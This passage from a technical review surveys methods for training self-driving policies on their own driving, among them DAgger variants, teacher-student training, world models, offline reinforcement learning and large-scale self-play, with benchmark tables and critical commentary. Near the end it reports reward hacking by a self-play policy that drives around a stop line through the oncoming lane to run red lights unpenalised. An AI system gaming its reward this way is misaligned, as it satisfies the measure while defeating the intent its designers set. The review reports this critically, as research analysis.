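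HG-DAgger therefore lets the human decide when to take over. The policy drives until the human feels it is going wrong, and the human then brings the car back and returns control. Only the human-driven stretches join the training data. In simulated and real driving tests, HG-DAgger did better than both DAgger and behaviour cloning. The policy can instead decide when to ask for help, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that this depends on well-chosen thresholds and accurate estimates. Sudden requests are also hard on a human driver, who needs time to take over smoothly.

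Spencer and colleagues also use the moments when the human doesn't intervene, since the policy's actions were presumably good enough then. When the human takes over, the preceding state was probably bad, and the next few seconds show how to recover. Their method turns both kinds of feedback into constraints on the policy's estimate of how good each action is. The policy learned to avoid collisions from scratch, in simulation and on a small real vehicle, with about one minute of human control.

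Interventions solve the problem of the human feeling out of control, but they still require an attentive supervisor for every hour of driving. A careful supervisor also takes over early, so the data will contain few recoveries from serious trouble. One who takes over late has already approved several seconds of bad driving by not reacting. Most recent work on driving has therefore tried to replace the human supervisor.

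### Using the recorded path as the expert

The easiest replacement is the recording. If the car is 30 cm left of where the human drove, the target is the human's next recorded position. This fails if the policy has made a different choice from the human. For example, if the human turned left at a junction and the policy drives straight on, steering back to the recorded path would mean cutting across the corner.

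Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, avoid such cases by controlling which of its own actions the policy carries out. Their method, CAT-K (closest among top K), starts from a traffic model that has already learned by behaviour cloning. At each step, it does the following for every road user:

1. Take the $K$ motion tokens that the policy considers most likely.
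2. Carry out the one that brings the road user closest to its next recorded position.
3. As the training label, use the token that would come closest to that position out of the whole list, including tokens the policy considers unlikely.

If $f(s,c)$ is the position that token $c$ leads to from state $s$, $V$ the full list of tokens and $d$ a distance, the executed token and the label are

$$c_t = \arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{top }K} d\!\left(f(s_t,c),\,s^{\text{log}}_{t+1}\right), \qquad c^{\text{label}}_t = \arg\min_{c\,\in\,V} d\!\left(f(s_t,c),\,s^{\text{log}}_{t+1}\right).$$

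$K$ controls the trade-off between following the policy's own predictions and staying close to the recording. With $K=1$, the road user always takes the policy's most likely token and may drift far from the recording. When $K$ covers all 2,048 tokens, the road user follows the recording as closely as the tokens allow, and the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning. The traffic model used $K=32$.

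The researchers tested the method on a single car by training a planner that receives a map and the positions of other road users. They started every version from the same cloned policy and ran it for 8 s in each of about 880 recorded scenes.

| Further training | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.68% | 0.53% |
| more behaviour cloning | 5.99% | 0.58% |
| unguided: always the most likely action | 4.33% | 1.38% |
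| CAT-K with $K=3$ | 4.22% | 0.35% |

CAT-K reduced collisions by a quarter and road departures by a third. If each scene counts once, however, road departures fell by only about two scenes with CAT-K and rose by about seven without guidance. The unguided policy had trained on its own states, but with labels that led back to a path it had left.

For traffic, CAT-K raised the WOSAC realism score of the 7-million-parameter SMART model from 0.759 to 0.770, above the 0.761 of a version 14 times larger. Carefully tuned ordinary behaviour cloning had already reached 0.767, so the method itself added closer to 0.003. That test lasts 8 s, and in the 31 s simulations by Xiao and colleagues, SMART and CAT-K had the same combined score, so any benefit at the longer horizon was too small to change that score.

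### Guided drives as new demonstrations

CAT-K doesn't suit camera-based policies. Many of these output whole paths instead of tokens, it is hard to calculate which plan would return the car to an exact position, and the images are too expensive to render afresh at every training step. Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *RoaD*, short for "Rollouts as Demonstrations", changed the method accordingly:

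1. The policy draws 64 possible plans for the next 6.4 s.
2. The simulator carries out the plan whose first 2 s come closest to the recording.
3. If even that plan is more than 3 m away, the software blends it into the recorded path over 3 s.
4. The images from this drive and the plans the car followed become new demonstrations for behaviour cloning.

The guided drive already contains a correction, so the researchers don't need to calculate one separately. They made three 20-second drives in each of 8,251 reconstructed scenes, about 140 hours in total. Their policy was a vision-language model that had trained on 20,000 hours of human driving. They then tested the policy on 920 other scenes in AlpaSim, with three runs per scene. Each rate is the share of runs with that kind of incident.

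| Further training | At-fault collisions | Left the drivable area | km between incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.3% | 28.3% | 0.44 |
| more human driving | 6.3% | 27.8% | 0.42 |
| recorded drives, redrawn by the simulator | 4.6% | 25.8% | 0.50 |
| RoaD without choosing the closest plan | 5.8% | 25.4% | 0.48 |
| RoaD without blending | 5.2% | 24.9% | 0.50 |
| RoaD | 2.4% | 21.0% | 0.63 |

(The road-departure rates are high because the dataset counts only the area between lane markings as drivable.)

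Most of the improvement came from the guided drives, though some came from the policy getting used to simulated images, as the row with redrawn recordings shows. Both forms of guidance were necessary because, without them, the policy mostly trains on what it would have done anyway.

A second round of guided drives raised the distance between incidents to 0.66 km, but collisions also rose, to 4.2%. The policy also improved in scenes built with a different rendering technique, from 0.33 to 0.58 km between incidents, so it had not merely learned the quirks of one simulator. However, the tests excluded incidents more than 4 m from the recorded path, where the images become unreliable, so they show that RoaD reduces small departures but provide little evidence about recovery from large ones.

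### When the recording gives the wrong answer

The main objection to these methods is that a recorded action was right for the human's position and timing but may be wrong for the policy's. Suppose a human driver turned left just before an oncoming van arrived, and the policy reaches the same junction one second later. The recorded path now crosses the van's path, and a label that pulls the car towards the human's position would train it to speed up. The policy should wait, but the recording contains no example of waiting.

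Errors in lane position cause less trouble. A car 30 cm off centre can usually return to the human's line within two seconds, whatever the traffic is doing. So the recording remains a reasonable guide to lane position for longer than to speed or route choice.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues tested this on a camera-based policy by taking more or less guidance from the human's drive. Using the human's pace or path as the target for states the policy had reached gave no measurable gain in score and added between 3 and 18 scenes with an at-fault collision or road departure. (Most of these trials used a single training run.)

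CAT-K and RoaD address the objection by keeping the car close enough to the recording for its labels to stay valid. But a policy that never strays far during training still doesn't encounter the states it would reach on its own, and training on those states was the reason for letting it drive. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues note that all such methods are limited by assuming that the recorded drive remains good behaviour after small deviations. These methods also need a policy that already drives well enough for one of its plans to be near the human's.

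To train on larger errors, the labels have to come from something that can judge a state the human never reached.

### A teacher that sees the map

*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl et al., 2026) uses a second policy, the teacher, for this. The teacher receives the exact map and the position and speed of every road user, so its simulator doesn't have to draw images and can run very quickly. Reinforcement learning rewards the teacher for progress along the route in the correct lane and penalizes it for collisions and leaving the road. The run continues after a penalty, so the teacher also practices returning to the road.

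The camera-based student then trains on its own drives:

1. The student drives freely in AlpaSim, with no pull towards the recording.
2. For each state it reaches, the software places the teacher in the same position in the simpler simulator and lets it drive on for a few seconds.
3. The teacher's path becomes the label for the student's plan.
4. The student trains on its 512 most recent drives, 32 of which are new in each round.

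Unlike DAgger, OPTED discards old data, so the training set reflects the current policy's mistakes. The researchers trained two students, a camera-based version of TransFuser v6 and VaVAM, a planner built on a video model. They compared OPTED with behaviour cloning in the same scenes and with RoaD's blending step. They could not use RoaD's method of choosing between 64 plans because their students output only one. The AlpaSim scores in the table are out of 100.

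| Training | TransFuser: score | TransFuser: at-fault collisions | VaVAM: score | VaVAM: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| released model | 26.5 | 10.2% | 3.9 | 18.6% |
| + behaviour cloning | 12.8 | 26.0% | 25.2 | 12.8% |
| + RoaD's blending only | 32.9 | 17.1% | 30.7 | 11.0% |
| + OPTED | 41.8 | 23.4% | 37.1 | 13.5% |

Behaviour cloning cut TransFuser's open-loop error in these scenes from 4.34 m to 0.60 m but halved its driving score. OPTED drove best despite a larger open-loop error of 1.67 m.

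With OPTED, TransFuser's road departures nearly halved, but its collision rate more than doubled. Only the first incident in each run counts, so a car that leaves the road after five seconds can't record a later collision, while one that stays on the road meets more traffic. Da Col and colleagues report that the distance driven per collision was about the same as before. Training TransFuser on its own states therefore mainly reduced drift and left the underlying collision risk roughly unchanged. VaVAM improved on both collisions and road departures.

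Some of VaVAM's remaining failures came from planning the wrong speed rather than from unfamiliar positions. VaVAM doesn't receive the car's speed and learned mostly from slow city driving, so on a motorway it planned paths that were much too slow. The controller tried to brake hard enough to follow them, and the car swerved off the road. Limiting the combined braking and steering force to what the tyres can provide raised VaVAM's score after OPTED from 37.1 to 50.6.

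The teacher limits what the student can learn. It scored only 64.8 when its plans drove the car in AlpaSim, and its labels assume that other road users will keep to their recorded paths. A teacher that drives better also isn't always better at teaching. In a separate experiment without cameras, two teachers with memory scored higher than the one the researchers chose, but their students kept only 66% and 56% of their teachers' distance between infractions, compared with 90% for the chosen teacher's student. A teacher with memory relies on its history, which it loses when the software places it in the student's state.

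In the same experiment, having a teacher greatly reduced the practice needed. A student reached 95% of the teacher's score after 6,800 practice drives, while direct reinforcement learning from the same starting point needed 6.2 million.

### Practising in a learned simulator

comma.ai's drifting policy led the company to train its driver-assistance model on its own driving too. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* describes two simulators built from real recordings. One estimates the depth of each pixel and redraws the image from the car's new position. The other is a *world model*, a neural network that generates the next camera image from the previous ones and the car's movement.

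The labels come from a version of the world model that also takes as input one second of the recording from a few seconds in the future. The company calls this *future anchoring*. The future footage shows where the human's car will be, so the model can plan a path there from wherever the simulated car is now. Without the anchor, it has the same weakness as the cloned policy. When the company pushed the simulated car half a metre to the left, the anchored model steered back. The driving policy has to learn to make these corrections from past images alone.

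*Learning to Drive from a World Model* tested three versions of the policy in MetaDrive, a simulator that none of them had trained in. Each run started with a small offset.

| Training | Settled in the lane | Completed a lane change | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|
| recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| own driving, redrawn images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| own driving, world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

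The cloned policy again had the lowest open-loop error but failed most of the driving tests. This is some of the clearest evidence that training a policy on the states it reaches removes drift, because the tests involve little besides lane keeping and lane changes.

Both trained policies then steered real cars. Over about two months, 500 users made some 87,000 trips with them and had the system switched on for about half the distance (48% with redrawn images, 52% with the world model). These figures show that drivers were willing to use the policies, but not how often the policies failed, and the drivers were supervising throughout. A conventional cruise-control program set the speed, so the results concern steering only. According to the company's page for *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, the world-model version shipped in openpilot 0.10.

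Redrawn images caused the same kind of problem Pomerleau had with smeared lane markings. The distortions depended on how far the car had moved from the recorded path, and the policy learned to infer its correction from them. To counter this, comma.ai added noise to limit how much information the image-processing layers can pass on. Redrawing also works only within about 4 m of the original path and freezes the surroundings, so neighbouring drivers never react to a swerve.

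A world model could in principle generate that reaction, but the anchor still comes from the recording, and the generated scene adapts to the anchor. In one of the company's examples, the simulated traffic light turns green because the human's car had driven on by that point in the recording. A policy can learn from this kind of simulation how to return to its lane, but the simulation is poorly suited to teaching it when to stop, because the light changes to match what the human driver did next.

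Earlier, Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues at NVIDIA used a world model without generating images for the policy (*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). Their network compresses each scene into 512 numbers and predicts how they change after an action. During training, the policy sometimes continues from the predicted numbers instead of the recorded ones. The loss penalises any difference between the predictions and the expert's drive. Because the predictions depend on the policy's actions, the training software can trace a later difference back to an earlier steering command and correct that command. Each training drive lasted only 1.2 s, or 12 steps.

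In one CARLA town, this policy completed 80% of its routes without a crash, compared with 30% for a cloned policy of similar design. The researchers also repeatedly forced the steering 30° to one side for 0.3 s. In the example they show, the cloned policy hit a guardrail after the second push, while the other policy finished the route. In their experience, ten times more data did not stop the cloned policy from drifting.

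### Lao Siji: less drift, the same number of front collisions

*Lao Siji*, which also retrained openpilot's lane-keeping model, gives the most detailed breakdown of what such training fixes. In every model that Gao and colleagues tested before closed-loop training, road and route departures were 2.5 to 3.8 times as common as at-fault front collisions. They therefore decided to correct the steering and leave braking to the existing software.

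After training on human recordings, some of them seen from shifted positions, the policy went through five DAgger rounds. Each round kept only the states before the first serious mistake. For most of these states, a program with access to the map calculated a path back:

- The path leads to the centre of the route, shifted by up to 0.5 m to match the human's position in the lane.
- It removes the offset and heading error within 2, 2.5 or 3 s, whichever is the shortest that avoids a sideways acceleration above 4 m/s².
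- If the car is more than 5 m or 60° off, or if the path would pass an obstacle more closely than the human did, the program gives no label.
- The label can keep the policy's planned speed or raise it, but never lower it.

This takes only the lane position from the human's drive, the part of a recording that stays valid longest. In two of the rounds, the policy received only a penalty for planning to pass within 0.3 m of a road edge or another road user, and no path. The penalty could shift the plan sideways but not shorten it.

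The table shows why drives scored zero in the 433 AlpaSim test scenes, before and after these rounds.

| Reason for a zero score | Recordings only | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| left the road or the route | 56 | 16 |
| at-fault front collision | 15 | 15 |
| other | 20 | 4 |

The policy improved most on turns. In the 80 scenes with a turn, route exits fell from 21 to 3 and road departures from 14 to 6. The average score over all scenes rose from 0.77 to 0.91 out of 1, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. When the researchers left the labelled states out of the final training, the score dropped by 0.12 and the old pattern of failures returned. Leaving out the shifted recordings lowered another policy's score by 0.06, even though its training data still included all the states from its own drives. This may be because the shifts surround every recorded position, while a policy's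 drives cover only the places it went, but nobody tested this explanation.

Front collisions depended on the rule that limits the car's speed according to openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead. Removing that rule raised the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision from 15 to 76. By contrast, the number stayed between 12 and 18 across all the changes to the training data.

Training on a policy's own states may reduce traffic conflicts as well as drift if the labels include speed. RoaD's labels did, and its at-fault collisions fell by more than half. This experiment didn't test this, because its labels never included slowing down. Its unchanged collision count may also hide some improvement, because about 40 drives that used to end with the car off its road or route now continued, which gave the car more chances to hit something.

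The two kinds of failure seem to overlap. The final policies from three training runs had 44 front collisions, many with crossing or oncoming traffic during left turns or after a stop. In 31 of the 35 cases where the researchers could compare the timing, the policy was ahead of the human driver, typically by 2 s. A car in the correct lane can therefore still drift ahead in time and arrive before a gap in traffic has opened. The program raised the speed but never lowered it, which may have contributed.

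This kind of error is hard to study in AlpaSim because the replayed traffic does not react to the car. If the car turns early, an oncoming driver who would have braked in reality hits it. When the researchers made the car stop exactly where and for as long as the human had, the score did not measurably improve. The test does not account for traffic lights, and a car that stopped on time but set off slightly late was also hit, from behind.

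## Training with rewards and by self-play

A reward is a number that measures how well a drive is going, such as −1 for a collision and a small bonus for each metre of progress. Suppose a car has two wheels on the verge and is heading for a tree. Human recordings don't cover this situation, and a DAgger expert would have to supply the right steering angle. A reward only requires detecting the crash, which takes just a map and the positions of the road users. *Reinforcement learning* then finds the steering by trial and error, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected.

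This takes far more practice than learning from a teacher, as the OPTED experiments showed, so most of it takes place in simulation.

### Combining imitation with a reward

A reward for progress and safety gives a policy little reason to drive like a person, and human recordings contain almost no crashes to learn from. One loss can include both signals:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy's own drives}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

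Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five decisions a second, a crash 20 s ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The imitation term trains the policy on the recorded states, and the reward term on the states it reaches itself.

One round of training goes as follows:

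1. The policy drives in a batch of simulated scenes. It draws each action at random from its own probabilities, so it tries different things.
2. The simulator calculates the reward at every step.
3. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the total future reward from each state. The difference between the rewards that followed an action and this estimate is the action's *advantage*, $A_t$.
4. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
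5. It also trains the policy on a batch of recorded human drives, then starts the next round with the updated policy.

For the car on the verge, suppose the critic predicts a total reward of −0.4. In one run, the policy steers gently back and receives 0.1, for an advantage of +0.5. In another, it swerves, crashes and receives −1, for an advantage of −0.6. After many such runs, the policy usually steers back gently.

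Most of the methods below use *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how much one round can change the policy. If $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, there is nothing more to gain from a good action once its probability has risen by 20%.

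Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) is an early example of the combined approach. According to *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, the method combined imitation with reinforcement learning on real driving logs to make the policy more robust in safety-critical situations.

### Rewards for recorded drives

An algorithm can also calculate rewards for existing recordings and learn from those without any new driving, which is called *offline reinforcement learning*. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, compared this approach with cloning on about 200,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each 9 s long. The policies received the positions of nearby road users, points from the map, and ten points along the path the human went on to drive. The reward was

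$$r = \tanh\left(\frac{2\,r_{\text{route}} - 5\,p_{\text{safety}} - 3\,p_{\text{comfort}}}{10}\right).$$

The route term rewards speed along the route and penalises distance from it. The safety penalty starts when the car is less than 2.5 s from hitting the vehicle ahead, and the comfort penalty grows with acceleration and turning rate.

In this method, the critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The recordings contain almost no dangerous swerves, so the data can't correct a critic that overrates them. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) therefore adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

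$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]\right).$$

The first part lowers the critic's highest estimates, and the second raises its estimates for the actions the human took. The policy then learns to choose actions with high estimates.

Guillen-Perez tested the policies in closed loop on 1,000 new scenes. The table shows the share of scenes with each outcome.

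| Policy | Success | Collision | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, simple network | 5.2% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Cloning, separate encoders for each input type | 11.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| Cloning, transformer | 17.3% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
| CQL, same transformer | 54.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

The best cloned policy had a low one-step error, but in one scene it became unstable on a straight road and drifted off its path. In another scene, it drove in circles in dense traffic. CQL completed both scenes.

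The comparison doesn't establish Guillen-Perez's conclusion that offline reinforcement learning is essential for robust driving. The cloned transformer had overfitted its training data, and its collision rate is far higher than that of good cloned traffic models. Its squared-error loss also averages over different human choices, which could explain part of the gap. CQL still failed in nearly half of the scenes, mostly without colliding or leaving the road.

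### Learning the reward from recordings

Human-like driving is hard to capture in a formula, so *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell recorded driving from the policy's own. The policy gets a higher reward when its driving looks more like the recordings. Because the discriminator scores the policy's own rollouts, a car that drifts towards the road edge gets a low reward even if no recording shows how to recover.

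With many vehicles, this training often becomes unstable. In *DecompGAIL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this instability to penalising the wrong car. If two neighbouring cars collide, the scene around a third car looks unrealistic, so that car gets a low reward even though it drove well.

Their discriminator therefore scores each car $i$ only against the map ($S_i$) and against each neighbour $j$ separately ($I_{ij}$). Both scores are probabilities that the motion came from a recording. The reward is

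$$r_i = -\log(1-S_i) - \sum_{j} w_{ij}\log(1-I_{ij}),$$

where the weight $w_{ij}$ falls with distance. A map score of 0.5 contributes 0.69, while a score of 0.1 contributes only 0.11. Each car also receives a share of its neighbours' rewards, which discourages it from driving realistically at their expense.

The researchers started from a cloned version of SMART and trained it with the combined objective of PPO and the cloning loss. On 880 test scenes, the WOSAC realism score rose from 0.784 to 0.789, and the score for realistic collision rates rose from 0.967 to 0.984. Without the map part of the reward, the map-related score fell below that of the cloned model. On the 2025 leaderboard, the method scored 0.7864, slightly above CAT-K's 0.7846. These runs last 8 s, and the paper doesn't report longer ones.

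### Self-play with a simple reward

In *self-play*, copies of one policy drive all the vehicles and learn from rewards. When a car drifts out of its lane, its neighbours react, which recorded traffic can't do, and their reactions become part of the training. Early in training, every vehicle also meets neighbours that drive badly.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple reward. Each vehicle starts where a recorded vehicle did and gets 1 point for coming within 2 m of the recorded vehicle's final position. It loses 0.75 points for each collision or road departure. The network has about 50,000 parameters and trained for a day on one graphics processor (GPU).

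On 10,000 new Waymo scenes, an average of 99.81% of the vehicles in a scene reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. But many vehicles hardly had to move. On the training scenes, excluding vehicles that started next to their goals raised the collision and off-road rates to 0.5–0.6%. A collision rate of 0.5% per 9 s equals one collision per vehicle every 30 minutes, which matches the paper's rough estimate.

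The paper claims collision and off-road rates at least 15 times lower than those of leading imitation models, but this comparison may mix units. It reports the share of scenes with a failure for the imitation models, but for its own model it reports the share of vehicles that fail in each scene, averaged across scenes. About 9% of its own scenes contained at least one failure. If Liang's 60 s collision rate for SMART, a cloned model, counts vehicles, it is several times lower per minute than the paper's own collision rate, although the traffic was different.

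The reward can also favor colliding over waiting safely, because a vehicle that collides once and still reaches its goal earns 0.25, while one that waits safely until time runs out earns nothing. The researchers found that vehicles with distant goals tended to squeeze past others and had more collisions and road departures. Vehicles also disappear once they reach their goals, which makes the road emptier and safer for the rest.

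### Gigaflow

The largest published experiment of this kind is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. It uses no human driving data. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored versions of eight maps. Vehicles start at random places and drive to random destinations through a series of waypoints.

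One network with 6 million parameters controls everything from trucks to pedestrians. For each one, it receives the exact road layout, the offset $e$ from the lane centre, the heading error $\psi$ relative to the lane, and the positions and speeds of up to 20 other road users, so it doesn't have to infer $e$ and $\psi$ from an image. Every 0.3 s, it chooses one of 12 combinations of changes in acceleration and steering.

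Each vehicle earns reward for reaching its goals and for driving centred in and aligned with its lane. It loses reward for colliding, running red lights or stop signs, and accelerating or braking too abruptly. The weights of these rewards and penalties vary randomly between vehicles. Each vehicle receives its own weights as an input but not those of the others, so a cautious vehicle has to cope with neighbours that may run a red light.

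As the policy improves, most of its training steps become uneventful, so the algorithm discards up to 80% of steps, those where the outcome was close to what the critic predicted. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the stated cost of less than $5 per million km, the full run cost under $8,000.

The headline result is an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. An incident is a collision or a road departure, and the simulator detects them as follows:

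- **Collision:** it traces the path of each vehicle's corners between two time steps and checks whether any of these lines crosses another vehicle.
- **Road departure:** it checks whether the vehicle's centre and four corners are on the road, then whether any part of the vehicle covers a point just outside the road edge.

During training, a tolerance of 15 cm prevents tiny gaps in the map from counting as road edges. Failures became so rare that software bugs would have caused most of them, so the team watched videos of the failures to find and fix the bugs.

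Seventeen and a half years of driving involve nearly 2 billion decisions, even at the slower rate used in training. This result is the clearest evidence that small errors don't have to build up over a long drive, but the policy had exact measurements of its position and drove in its own simulator.

### Comparing simulated distance with human crash rates

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The policy's figure is almost four times as high, but they don't claim that the policy is almost four times as safe as a human, and the two figures measure different things.

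The long test was easier than training because the team reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, let the policy act more often and gave every road user settings that prioritise safety. Human drivers, by contrast, share the road with people who are drunk, tired or reckless. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* by Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describes a smaller self-play experiment in which 49% of collisions involved at least one of the tenth of vehicles whose settings gave the least weight to avoiding collisions. If collisions were independent of this setting, the figure would be 19%. Removing such vehicles from the traffic can therefore considerably lengthen the distance between incidents.

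The other conditions also differ. Gigaflow's figures imply an average speed of about 20 km/h, and its vehicles can't suffer camera glare or burst tyres. On the other hand, its count includes every contact, while police reports miss many minor collisions. Human crash rates also vary widely with the place and the definition of a crash. For San Francisco, the paper cites one crash per 24,800 km, about 33 times the national rate.

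The Gigaflow policy's collision rate depends heavily on the simulator it is tested in. In Waymax, which replays Waymo scenes with rule-based vehicles, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Each scene covers less than 100 m, so the policy drove less than 24 km per collision. The team judged only five of these collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault, but counting only those five still gives less than 900 km per collision. Waymax is also a harsh test, in which replays of the recorded human drives collide slightly more often than the policy does.

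Simulated distance can still be useful for comparing two policies in the same traffic with the same counting rules. To compare a policy with human drivers, researchers would need real roads, the policy's actual sensors and one definition of a crash for both.

### Do the other vehicles have to learn too?

Xiaomi's *DriveZero* project suggests that a strong policy doesn't need full self-play, at least for current benchmarks. Its reward-trained policy, DriveRL, receives exact positions, starts from recorded nuPlan scenes and takes its goals from the recordings. By default, only the tested car learns, while the others follow their recorded paths or simple rules.

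Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\left(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\right),$$

where $h_t$ is a penalty for serious failures, $d_t$ is 1 if such a failure ends the drive, and $g_t$ is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$ lie between 0 and 1 and cover safety, traffic rules and comfort. Because the formula multiplies them, a car can't make up for a zero in one by doing well in the others.

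On the main nuPlan test set, DriveRL scored 95.2 out of 100 with replayed traffic and 94.3 with reacting traffic, where Gigaflow scored 93.8. Both did better than the rule-based PDM-Closed. Adding self-play helped DriveRL only a little. *DriveZero* attributes this to the benchmark, whose reacting vehicles follow a fixed formula, so a policy gains little by learning to interact more naturally.

The team did use self-play to train the policy for its real cars. DriveRL has driven a small fleet in traffic, with separate software to detect other road users and map the road. The report describes a demonstration on a crowded city street but gives no failure rate.

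### From exact positions to camera images

Self-play is cheap when the policy receives a list of positions, but large camera-based networks make every step much more expensive. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, therefore train a small policy with rewards and use it to teach a camera-based one:

1. The teacher learns by self-play from exact positions, with a reward like Gigaflow's, for 25 billion steps.
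2. The camera-based student drives all the vehicles in a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws road users as boxes and lane lines as flat strips. Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths.
3. As in OPTED, the teacher's path from each state the student reaches becomes the label.
4. The student then learns to handle real images. The researchers pair each photo with a Gigapixel drawing of the same scene and train the image-processing layers to give similar outputs for both. The planning layers stay fixed.

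The second and third steps together are called *self-play DAgger*. In a test with a smaller network, this method reached a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images.

The next table compares training methods for a version of DrivoR that outputs a single plan, tested on HUGSIM scenarios at four difficulty levels. The first row is a policy that cloned human drives. The others trained in Gigapixel before adapting to real images.

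| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, human drives | 60.3 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 20.7 |
| Cloning in Gigapixel | 45.2 | 22.7 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 18.6 |
| DAgger, student drives one car | 61.8 | 32.0 | 15.1 | 24.3 | 30.1 |
| Self-play DAgger | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |

Most of the gain over cloning in Gigapixel, 11.5 points, came from training on the student's own driving. Self-play, where the student controls all the vehicles, added 3.1 points but didn't help on the hard scenarios. Part of the 3.1 points may come from more data, since every vehicle produces training examples.

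The last step mattered as much as the driving practice. The average score dropped from 33.2 to 18.5 when the researchers trained the image-processing layers to reproduce the student's plans but not its internal image features.

The standard DrivoR scored 38.5 after self-play DAgger and 35.7 after cloning human drives, but on the extreme scenarios the cloned version scored higher, at 32.5 against 21.6. Rowe and colleagues found that it drove faster and so escaped vehicles that the simulator steered towards it, while the self-play version gave way and often got stuck. The cloned version collided at an average of 5.3 m/s, compared with 2.0 m/s for the self-play version.

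The camera-based student in *DriveZero* trains only on recorded images, with DriveRL's paths as labels, and never experiences its own errors. Yet it scored 39.4 on HUGSIM, slightly above the best self-play DAgger student, and 46.6 with additional simulated scenes. This raises the question of whether a student has to drive during training, but the two students use different image-processing networks, so this isn't a direct comparison of training methods. The student may also benefit because the teacher can show what to do for destinations the human didn't choose. On NAVSIM, a smaller version of the student scored 93.9 with human paths as labels, 93.6 with DriveRL's paths, and 94.4 when DriveRL also demonstrated alternative destinations.

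With enough computing power, developers can also apply rewards to a camera-based policy directly. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes AlpaGym, an open-source framework for doing this with rendered images in AlpaSim.

### What a reward leaves out

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a system like Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu, where they eventually want to use it on a real car. They trained two small networks on a map with 436 km of lanes. The one that avoided collisions better, a transformer, rarely hit other vehicles in CARLA. But it scored only 23 out of 100 on Longest6, compared with Gigaflow's 92, and many of its failures were traffic violations.

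The reward penalised crossing a stop line at a red light, but each line covered only the lane leading into the junction. The policy sometimes steered into the oncoming lane, went around the line and drove through the red light without a penalty. This behaviour, known as *reward hacking*, accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the others happened because CARLA uses a stricter rule for cars already past the line when the light changes.

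The reward had no term for giving way at a stop line. In 63 constructed scenes, two cars driven by the same policy approached a junction or roundabout at the same time, one of them from a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, although it had priority. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene, so the policy had learned to avoid collisions without learning which car should go first.

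A human driver on the main road would not expect to give way. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car. It and the oncoming car both stopped, and neither made room for the other. At crosswalks, the policy let a waiting pedestrian cross in only 39% of the test scenes. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it drove past in front of them in 15% of the scenes.

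Some of these problems may shrink with more training. The transformer trained on 57 years of simulated driving, while Gigaflow trained on 9,500 years and had about ten times as many parameters. Gigaflow ran very few red lights with what appears to be a similar reward, and Sisask and colleagues don't know why.

Gigaflow's driving isn't especially human-like either. Its WOSAC realism score was 0.62, lower than the scores of SMART and even the rule-based SUMO in Liang's comparison. Differences between versions of the test may explain part of the gap.

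A policy can also learn behaviour that works only because of errors in the simulator. Sisask and colleagues' early policies took bends at impossible speeds until the team limited tyre grip. The policies also made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the team varied how strongly the training cars responded to steering and acceleration, by up to 10% either way. The policies didn't receive these values, so they had to learn to steer well without knowing exactly how the car would respond.

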